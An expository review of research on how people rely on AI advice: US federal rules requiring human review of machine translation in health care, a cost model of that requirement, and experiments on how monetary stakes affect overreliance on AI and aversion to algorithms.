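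Three days later, HHS announced a change to a related regulation under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The regulation had also prohibited policies that look neutral but unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage (disparate impact). Giving every patient instructions in English is an example of such a policy. HHS removed that prohibition, as the Justice Department had done in its own Title VI regulation (Federal Register, 2025). In the National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, de Kervor called the old prohibition a "critical safeguard" against such policies.

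LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from an association of nonprofit services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The change therefore left the Section 1557 clause as it was. But HHS's older Title VI guidance on language access, which it was still posting in July 2026, looks weaker because its legal basis, according to HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI*, is the part of the regulation that dealt with discriminatory effects.

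The December 2024 letter is also less secure than the clause. HHS's civil rights office withdrew several documents in January 2026 (*Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*), although Nguyen was still citing the letter in May. Withdrawing the letter would change little, since HHS gave much the same advice on emergencies and warnings when it published the regulation.

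Enforcement is harder to judge because HHS doesn't appear to have announced any action against an organization for using unreviewed machine translation. It does still pursue failures of communication. In September 2026, it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the emergency care of a deaf patient (HHS, 2026). That case concerned disability, so it is weak evidence of the risk of enforcement against a hospital that hands out unreviewed translations.

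### Discouraging the tool or warning the patient

The British National Health Service's guidance for primary care is simpler and advises against machine translation. Vieira's survey suggests that such advice doesn't stop people from using it, but the survey included people outside the health service and seems to have no American counterpart, so it can't show which approach works better. General advice against machine translation also doesn't help a nurse decide whether to use it to tell a patient when lunch is, while the American conditions at least distinguish that message from a consent form.

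According to Nguyen, California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI communications in health care that no human has reviewed. A disclaimer costs far less than a translator and doesn't delay the patient. It may prompt some patients to ask questions, but those who can't read the English original still have no way to find errors in the translation. Another California bill, AB 1242, which was pending in the state senate in May 2026, would exclude AI without human review from the legal definitions of a qualified interpreter and a qualified translator.

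### Whether mandatory review protects patients

HHS justifies the requirement by saying that machine translation still carries "significant potential for error". One commenter told HHS that on a state health department's website, "the vaccine is not required" had become "the vaccine is not necessary" in Spanish. The Spanish version is fluent, but it could persuade someone that they don't need the vaccine. An employee who reads only English would be unlikely to notice the error, like the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who reads both languages can catch such mistakes, and in Brewster and colleagues' study, correcting machine drafts closed most of the gap with professional translation.

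Youdelman and de Kervor describe 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved language barriers and together cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters. These cases show that mistakes can be expensive for providers as well as patients, but not how often mistakes happen or whether reviewing written translations would prevent them.

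The main objection is that review takes time and costs money, so a hospital that can't provide a reviewed translation may well provide none. In comments on the proposed rule, insurers and providers argued that machine translation can reduce costs in some cases. Professional translation is slow, and the research that Khoong cites suggests that few patients who prefer a language other than English get discharge instructions in that language. The rule may not have caused this shortage.

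The rule's wording could make this worse, because the clause requiring review applies only if an organization uses machine translation. A hospital that hands out an unreviewed Vietnamese machine translation of a medication list clearly breaks the rule, but one that hands out the list in English may be able to argue that it took "reasonable steps" by, for example, having an interpreter explain it. So a cautious legal department might prefer to give the patient nothing written in Vietnamese, even if the machine translation would have helped.

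Whether the rule prevents more harm than it causes depends largely on how many patients get the reviewed translation. Suppose a harmful misunderstanding occurs with 8% of unreviewed translations, 1% of reviewed ones and 30% of documents left in English. If every patient would otherwise get an unreviewed translation, there would be 8 misunderstandings per 100 patients. Under the rule, a share *s* of patients get a reviewed translation and the others get only English, so the rate becomes 0.01*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*). If 90% get the reviewed version, there are about 4 misunderstandings per 100 patients. If only half do, there are 15 or 16. With these rates, the rule reduces misunderstandings only if *s* is above about 76%.

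The loss from each misunderstanding doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies all three rates equally. Higher stakes make the rule more valuable if most patients get reviewed translations and more harmful if many get nothing. A less accurate tool lowers the threshold. If 25% of unreviewed translations led to harm, as might happen in a poorly supported language, the rule would reduce harm if at least about 17% of patients got a reviewed one. The case for mandatory review is therefore strongest for languages that software translates badly, although qualified translators may be hardest to find for some of them.

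The calculation assumes that hospitals would otherwise use machine translation for everyone. If they would have left many documents in English anyway, patients lose fewer translations because of the rule. The 30% figure is also lower if an interpreter goes over the English document aloud, though the patient may forget the details at home.

Nobody seems to have measured *s*. Correcting a short draft takes a translator only minutes, so review need not delay a patient long if a translator is ready to start. Most of the delay may come from finding one, especially at night.

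According to Youdelman and de Kervor, 18 states reimburse language services in their Medicaid and children's insurance programs, but Medicare and most private insurers do not, so hospitals usually pay for interpreters and translators themselves. They cite a 2017 study estimating that easier access to interpreters saved $161,404 a month per hospital, after paying for the interpreters, because fewer patients had to return. Written translations might bring similar savings, but that study doesn't show it. Reimbursing hospitals for review would encourage them to keep translators available, so a larger share of patients would go home with a checked translation.

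## Experiments that make wrong answers cost money

The American rule requires a check even when the person using the software sees no need for one. To test whether people become more careful by choice, researchers can randomly assign them to two groups and give both the same task and AI advice, but make only one group's pay depend on its answers. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference between the groups is probably due to the stakes. Surveys of doctors or public-service workers can't isolate that effect.

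### Film questions with an adviser that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. People rarely describe such details in writing online, so language models have little training data about them and tend to make up an answer. The model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong, so participants did better to ignore its advice or to say that they didn't know. If the model had been accurate, a high rate of reliance would have proved little, because following good advice is sensible.

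The first two experiments put no money at stake. Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. When they could ask the AI, they declined only 6% and 3% of them.

Studies 2, 3 and 4 added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The other participants lost nothing for a wrong answer. With the penalty, answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so anyone less sure than that should choose "I don't know". The table shows the results.

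| Study and group | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

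Study 3 is the best test of how stakes affect people who can choose whether to consult an AI, because a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. Stakes cut the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. They raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it, and raised the share of correct answers with AI from 11% to 16%. Asking for advice was free, so the drop in requests suggests that some people trusted the AI less when money depended on the answer. They may instead have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but then stakes should also have raised accuracy among people without AI, and in Study 3 they didn't.

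The improvement from stakes was small compared with the damage the AI did. Under the payment rule in Study 3, participants with AI and stakes lost about 6 cents per question, because they got 16% right and 76% wrong. Participants with AI but no stakes would have lost 7.6 cents per question under the same rule. Participants with stakes but no AI lost half a cent per question, and anyone who typed "I don't know" six times lost nothing.

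In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payments only once, at the start, and asked for a confidence rating after each answer. Stakes did not significantly change how often people said "I don't know", with or without AI, but they led to more correct answers in both groups and reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the payments, or that rating their confidence had encouraged them to guess, and designed Study 3 to avoid both problems.

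In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in search engines. Among people who saw this advice, stakes raised "I don't know" responses from 1% to 7% and correct answers from 7% to 14%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know". None of the three experiments supported this, although people with AI said "I don't know" so rarely that a weaker effect would have been hard to detect.

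The confidence ratings from Study 2 help explain why stakes changed so little. Participants with stakes but no AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average and got 33% of the questions right. With AI, they rated it at 73.5 and got 17% right. If the ratings are read as probabilities, a typical participant with AI thought an answer had about a 74% chance of being right, so answering was the sensible choice under the payment rule. These participants correspond to the user in the cost model who misjudges *p*.

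### Puzzles and mazes that people can check

A reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to check its answer, whereas few people can check a detail of a film they barely remember. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but simple arithmetic shows it costs 5 cents.

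Participants could consult GPT-4o as they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification. In Study 1, which paid no bonuses, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

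Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the rest. But the term describes a state of mind, and the experiments mainly recorded answers. Someone who worked through the assistant's justification and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

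Study 3 tested whether rewards would change how people responded to the assistant's advice. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among people who consulted the assistant, bonuses and feedback together raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the rate at which they accepted right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%.

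This effect is much larger than in the film experiments, but the design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback showed participants when the assistant had misled them, so after three or four puzzles they could have worked out that it was often wrong and started checking for that reason alone. The rise in acceptance of right advice suggests that people were telling good answers from bad ones, since general distrust would have lowered it, but either the money or the feedback could have prompted that extra care. A third group with bonuses and no feedback would have shown the effect of the money alone.

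Participants also solved one randomly placed puzzle without the assistant. Bonuses and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, and raised accuracy when the assistant was wrong from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the group without bonuses and by about 19 in the group with them. People with bonuses and feedback were better at the puzzles in general, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy at least as much, compared with working alone. These comparisons are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant.

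Serious decisions are often urgent, and a deadline can leave no time for a check that the stakes would justify. In Study 2, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the assistant was available. People who consulted it followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). On the puzzle without the assistant, accuracy under the time limit was 32.6%. So the assistant does not seem to have lowered overall accuracy under the time limit, even though it was wrong about half the time.

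Another experiment on a task that people can check varied money without also adding feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of checking. They had participants solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In hard mazes, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance, both when the AI gave only an answer and when it also highlighted its route.

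Another study measured how much 76 people valued an easier way to check the AI's answer. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find roughly the amount at which each person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written explanation. Many of them were evidently giving up money to save effort, as assumed in the cost model. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect serious consequences to discourage reliance in the same way as a bonus, but acknowledge that their findings on low-stakes mazes may not apply to fields such as medicine and law.

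### Tasks where extra effort helps little

Hotel reviews are much harder to check than mazes. Haduong and Smith (2024), in a paper that shares the main title *Raising the Stakes* with Johnson's, asked people to decide whether reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Participants judged each review alone, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. This order makes it possible to calculate two measures of relative reliance:

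- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. The measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those don't show whose answer the person relied on. Both measures reflect how well people's reliance matches the accuracy of the advice, so comparing scores at different stakes shows whether people judge advice better when they have more to lose.

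Haduong and Smith told one group that its pay was fixed. They told the other that each mistake would reduce a bonus, by 80 cents on half of the reviews (from a possible $2) and by 10 cents on the rest (from a possible $1). Compared with the fixed-pay group, relative AI reliance was significantly higher on the 80-cent reviews. Relative self-reliance was about the same on those reviews and lower on the 10-cent ones. They concluded that people use advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

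There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with performance pay, so the supposedly better use of advice did not produce better answers. The main effect in the first experiment was only 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would not normally be statistically significant with 85 participants. Each person judged only eight reviews at each level of stakes. The AI and the participants were each right about half the time, so each measure depended on roughly two reviews per person, and a single decision could move someone's score by 50 percentage points. In a second experiment, the AI highlighted words to explain its verdict, and the advantage for high stakes was no longer significant.

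Performance pay was only a weak predictor of relative AI reliance in Haduong and Smith's own regressions (p < 0.1, short of the usual threshold of 0.05), and it did not predict relative self-reliance. The study is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes improve the use of AI advice.

Johnson used the same two measures with a different task and found signs that higher stakes made matters worse. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. People in one group stood to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy was too low, and read that the disease was mild. Those in the other group stood to lose £4.50, had to meet a stricter accuracy standard and read that the disease was life-threatening. Everyone received £4.50 in the end, but participants didn't know this while they worked.

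The group with higher stakes took longer to make decisions with AI support but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. Its median relative self-reliance was 33%, compared with 42% for the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Relative AI reliance was similar in the two groups. Johnson suggests that people who felt under pressure and unsure of their own judgment may have deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

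Copying the AI was a poor strategy for these participants. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 images (70%), and the higher-stakes group earned no bonus at an accuracy of 75% or below. Someone who always followed the AI would have earned no bonus in that group and about £1 in the other. Participants should have had some warning from the practice images, because the AI was also right on 70% of those and they saw the correct diagnoses.

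The extra time also helped less at higher stakes. In the lower-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer to decide had about three times the odds of keeping a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. At higher stakes, the estimates imply almost no relationship (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). People also take longer over cases they find difficult, so this doesn't establish that extra thought was useless. The study had only 52 participants and changed the money, wording and required accuracy together, so it is better evidence that higher stakes can fail to help than that they generally do harm.

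Larger samples or other tasks might have given a different result, but a bonus also failed to help in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which studied human raters working with and without AI assistance. Without assistance, accuracy was 67.3% for raters with no bonus and 68.9% for those with one, which was not a statistically significant difference. With assistance, raters with a bonus were slightly less accurate, though again not significantly. The bonus did not appear to reduce overreliance, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that a bonus did so with mazes.

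The cost model could explain much of this disagreement. People may try harder when money is at stake, but trying harder protects them only if it raises *d*, the share of errors they catch. People can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but those who judged hotel reviews did no better than chance and had no obvious way to improve by spending more time. This explanation fits Johnson's results less well, because participants could download a tutorial that described the symptoms. No experiment here has tested the explanation directly by raising the same stakes on a task that people can check and on one that they can't.

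### Paying people to solve problems themselves

Even people who know exactly how accurate an AI is may have a reason to follow it too often. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Suppose a correct answer earns *G*, a wrong one loses *B*, and working out the answer alone takes effort worth *E*. A person who wants the best return should follow the AI whenever

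*A* ≥ *H* − *E* ÷ (*G* + *B*),

where *A* is the AI's chance of being right and *H* is the person's own. The last term is the accuracy that a person will give up to avoid the effort. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, the term is about 0.17. Someone with an 80% chance of being right alone should then follow an AI that is right only 65% of the time. If a correct answer earns 60 pence, the term falls to less than 0.02, and following that AI no longer makes sense.

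Under the model, people therefore follow inferior advice less often as the stakes rise, and when the effort is small, much of that change happens at low stakes. Raising the stakes from 60 pence to £600 can remove only the last 0.02. Any remaining overreliance must come from something else, such as a mistaken belief about who is more accurate.

Holstein and colleagues then tested whether a bonus for working alone would make up for the effort. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on screen. Participants could accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to classify the photograph themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for classifying it themselves, but only when the AI had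 low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, on images where AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer, on images where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct, on images where AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Correct, on images where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

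Both bonuses made people accept the AI's suggestion less often, even on images where the AI was more accurate than they were, but accuracy on those images still rose. One reason is that participants saw the suggestion before choosing whether to solve the problem themselves, so they could enter the same answer and collect the bonus. With the bonus on every image, 45.4% of the answers people entered themselves matched the AI's, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants said they had entered the AI's answer for the money.

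An employer who counted how often staff overrode an AI would run into the same problem, because staff can override it without thinking independently. The targeted bonus worked better. It raised accuracy by about 7 points on the images where people outperform the AI, but by only one point overall. It also increased mental effort, and people finished fewer images in the time allowed. Since the maximum total payment was the same in all three groups, the experiment shows the effect of rewarding independence, not of raising the stakes.

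### Small sums, poor advisers and lopsided losses

All of these experiments involved small sums. A participant who copied every wrong answer in the film experiments stood to lose 60 cents, while a mistranslated dose can injure someone. Holstein and colleagues' model suggests that whether larger sums would produce larger effects depends on the effort involved. A few pence may be enough to make someone look at a photograph again, but not to make them spend 40 minutes waiting for an interpreter.

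The advisers were also much worse than the tools most people now use. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong about nearly every film question, Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong on about half of the puzzles, and the AI in the hotel-review study was wrong on half of the sampled reviews. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the film questions. All three got the hardest one wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others.

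Participants who expected the AI to be right were therefore drawing a reasonable conclusion from their experience elsewhere. Researchers need plenty of wrong answers to measure how people respond to them, but this makes accepting the AI's advice look more foolish than it would in daily life. Suppose a tool is wrong 8 times in 100, as in the cost model's example, and people reject wrong advice as often as in Shaw and Nave's third study. Out of every 100 answers, they would follow 6 or 7 wrong ones without bonuses and feedback, and 4 or 5 with them. The second figure may be too low, because people who see the tool succeed 92 times in 100 have less reason to look for mistakes than people who see it fail every other time.

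The participants risked only their own money, so we can learn little from the experiments about an employee whose mistake would harm a patient. Unlike the players in Han and colleagues' translation game, the participants also could not pay for a better adviser. Those who doubted the AI had to rely on their own knowledge or, in the film experiments, decline to answer.

The film experiments also differed from most serious decisions in that a right answer earned exactly as much as a wrong one lost. If a right answer gains *G* and a wrong one loses *B*, acting on an answer is worthwhile only when the chance that it is right exceeds *B* ÷ (*G* + *B*). When the two amounts are equal, this threshold is 50%, whether 10 cents or $10,000 is at stake. Raising both amounts together gives people a reason to find out more before answering, but if they can't, it gives them no reason to demand more certainty.

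In serious decisions, the possible loss is often far larger than the gain. If an unchecked translation saves $40 when it is right and costs $10,000 when it is wrong, the user should be more than 99.6% sure it is right before using it. A person who is 74% sure, like the average participant with AI and stakes in Study 2, is right to answer a film question for 10 cents but should not use that translation if declining costs nothing. If the penalty for a wrong film answer rose to 30 cents and the reward stayed at 10, participants would need to be more than 75% sure to justify answering. If people adjust to the stakes, many more participants should then say "I don't know", even if they trust the AI as much as before.

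## Choosing a weaker human adviser when the consequences are serious

In most of the payment experiments, the AI was wrong so often that people usually gained by trusting it less. When software outperforms the available human, the same caution makes failure more likely. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human adviser to an algorithm known to perform better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it over a worse human forecaster. In one of their tasks, the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm, according to the review *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

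Rejecting a better algorithm does little harm if the task is choosing a recipe. But if people do it more often when a decision is serious, they rely on the algorithm too little in the cases where that does the most harm.

### Six services with the same odds

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student chose either an algorithm or human experts to carry out the service. A card drawn from a pack decided whether it succeeded, and students could see that the algorithm's pack had seven winning cards out of ten and the experts' pack had six. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

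Before choosing, the students rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.42 | 45.83% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48.00% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 54.55% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 39.13% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 25.00% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24.00% |

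In the three serious settings combined, 49.30% of students chose the humans, compared with 29.17% in the three mild ones (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected students to focus more on the success rates when the decision was serious. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion".

The six tasks differ in much more than their consequences, so the seriousness of the decision may not explain the gap. Judging a criminal file raises moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. When the students took part in 2020, computers were already standard in weather forecasting but few people had ridden in a self-driving car, so students may have found a 70% success rate easier to believe for the weather. Among the three grave settings, students chose the humans least often for MRI scans, which they rated the most serious. With only 22 to 25 students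 per setting, though, this could easily be due to chance.

Filiz and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that their main result holds despite them. In a regression across all 143 students, whatever their setting, each extra point of perceived seriousness was associated with a fall of about 3.9 percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm. But each student rated only one setting, and the highest ratings came mostly from those thinking about scans, cars or trials, so the regression doesn't separate the effect of seriousness from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

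### One business decision, described in two ways

In a later experiment, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 2026) kept the task the same and varied the consequences. They had 150 students imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. The students could follow an experienced and highly respected management consultant, who succeeded in 60 of 100 such cases, or a specialized computer program, which succeeded in 70. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's turnover and profit. The others read that a failure would dramatically reduce both and threaten its survival.

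| Students | Chose the consultant, trivial consequences | Chose the consultant, grave consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.33%) | 23 of 75 (30.67%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.54%) | 17 of 47 (36.17%) |
| 51 other students | 7 of 23 (30.43%) | 6 of 28 (21.43%) |

For all the students together, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to an increase of about 27 percentage points. The result for business students is much clearer (p = 0.008), and Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with such decisions. But the hypothesis was about students in general, and subtracting the business students from the total shows that the other 51 chose the consultant slightly less often when the consequences were grave. In a group that small,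 the reversal could easily be chance, but it makes the overall finding look less secure than the business students' result suggests. Most students chose the better adviser in both versions, including 69% of those who read that the company might not survive.

Students in this experiment only read about the stakes. A successful decision earned them €1 in both versions, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average either way. Filiz and colleagues kept the reward the same because each student saw only one version and couldn't have compared rewards. They suggest repeating the experiment with people who face both decisions and earn more for the serious one. The result shows how students respond to a story about a company in danger. Managers may respond differently when their own company is in danger. Real payments did make people ask for AI advice less often in Marcoccia and colleagues'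 experiments, but that AI was nearly always wrong, so asking less was sensible.

If only success matters, the program is the right choice in both versions, as in the cost model when the human makes more errors than the tool. Suppose a company gains *G* from success and loses *B* from failure. Following an adviser who succeeds with probability *s* has an expected value of *sG* − (1 − *s*)*B*. Choosing the program, which succeeds 70% of the time, over the consultant, who succeeds 60% of the time, adds 0.10 × (*G* + *B*). This gain is always positive and grows with the amounts at stake. For a company that would gain €1 million from success and lose €9 million from failure, choosing the consultant costs €1 million on average.

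Risk aversion doesn't change the answer. A cautious person may reasonably accept a lower average return to avoid a disaster, but the consultant is also the riskier choice, failing 40 times in 100 compared with the program's 30.

### Reasons to choose the consultant anyway

A manager may care about blame as well as whether the decision succeeds, because following a respected consultant may be easier to defend than following a computer. Suppose a failure costs the manager $9,000 in lost pay, whoever gave the advice. With the consultant, the manager's expected loss is 40% of $9,000, or $3,600. If the blame for trusting a program would be as bad as losing another $3,000, the expected loss with the program is 30% of $12,000, which is also $3,600. If the blame would be any worse, the manager is better off with the consultant, although the company would still do better with the program.

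Fear of blame could explain why more students chose the consultant when the consequences were serious, because few people investigate a trivial failure. But the bankruptcy was imaginary, so nobody would have blamed the students for it. For fear of blame to affect their choice, they would have had to imagine the manager's position quite fully or apply a habit they had learned elsewhere.

Some students may have doubted the stated success rates. The program's 70% might come mostly from routine decisions, and it might succeed no more than half the time on unusual ones. If the consultant still succeeds 60% of the time on unusual decisions, a student who thinks this one is more likely than not to be unusual should choose the consultant. A decision that could destroy a company may well seem unusual, so this doubt could also grow with the stakes. General distrust of the figures could not explain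 the difference between the two versions, because it would apply equally to both.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes doubts about an algorithm's ability from a dislike that would persist even if people knew the algorithm was just as good. Participants were told that answers to five economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favor the economists, so the experiment found no sign of either source of aversion. However, participants only had to judge the answers, which may matter. A meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluate it. The preference was also weaker when the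 decision had little personal relevance.

A consultant can also answer questions, explain the reasoning and take account of something the program was never told. The 60% success rate already includes any effect this has on the outcome, but a manager might want to understand the decision well enough to explain it to employees. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for advice tailored to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and respond to personal details, so wanting explanations or tailored advice is a weaker reason to reject a chatbot than to reject a program that only gives a recommendation.

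People may also choose a human in serious matters because they especially trust that kind of expert. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research from 2021 in which participants preferred human experts to AI more strongly for health care than for finance, though they were equally likely to follow AI recommendations in both fields. Participants also reported trusting medical professionals more than financial ones, which the researchers suggest may explain some of the difference in preference. In the six-service experiment, the human experts ranged from doctors to chefs, so some students who chose the human for MRI scans may have thought highly of doctors without having any special objection to the software.

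### Other tests of how importance changes the choice

More recent research found that people can also become more willing to choose the better performer when more is at stake. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 600 people to act as managers and assign projects to either an employee or an AI system. For each project, participants saw which of the two was expected to be more accurate and by how much, how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, and a label rating the project's importance to the organization as low, medium or high.

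Collins and colleagues calculated that it took 2.96 points of enjoyment to outweigh one point of accuracy at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the employee needed an enjoyment score of about 30 to offset that lead on an unimportant project and about 61 on an important one, on a scale that ran up to 100. The researchers also gave the choices to 21 language models, and all of them put more weight on accuracy as the stakes rose. At high stakes, five always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

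This result doesn't necessarily contradict the consultant experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Collins and colleagues' ratio compares accuracy with enjoyment, so it doesn't show whether people also became more inclined to favor a human simply for being human. The human in their study was a randomly selected employee without the consultant's reputation. Each participant also made 63 decisions at all three levels of importance, which probably drew attention to the stakes and the accuracy figures. The stakes were again only described, and participants' pay did not depend on their choices.

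In *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, Wang, Yin and Lv (2026) report experiments on psychological counseling with 1,000 consumers in China. Participants expected a language model to be more effective than a human expert for routine counseling, but less effective for a major psychological disorder. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people with serious problems look for professional credentials, sensitivity to emotion and someone clearly responsible. Participants rated hypothetical services and did not choose a counselor for themselves. The study also did not establish which service works better, so preferring the human for a severe disorder may be good judgment.

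Other researchers found no effect of stakes. Filiz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which people reacted no differently to an algorithm's error when the consequences, such as wrongly losing a job offer or a loan, were more serious. In a master's dissertation with 384 participants, Roberts found that higher stakes did not change how much weight people gave to AI investment advice, although they gave more weight to advice they thought came from a human. Together, these studies suggest that serious consequences sometimes make a trusted human expert more attractive, but they don't establish that people generally turn against better software as the stakes rise.

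### Why people who prefer humans still use chatbots

People often say they would rather have human advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human) for ten topics, including finance and health. The average was 62.87, and technology was the only topic where they leaned toward AI. Yet more than a billion people use AI, and many ask chatbots about the same subjects.

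One explanation is that the average aversion to AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 people, found an aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human service would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI service only about 56% of the time. The aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies, so people may avoid AI less often in daily life than laboratory results suggest.

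The experiments also make the human unusually easy to choose. The students paid nothing for the consultant and didn't have to wait, whereas a real expert may charge hundreds of dollars or have no appointments for weeks. Someone who thinks a doctor's answer is worth $30 more than a chatbot's will still ask the chatbot if seeing the doctor costs $100. For many questions, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search or no advice at all.

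Talking to a human adviser can also be embarrassing. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most wanted to discuss it with a human, except when the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. People may therefore take even a serious problem to a chatbot if it embarrasses them.

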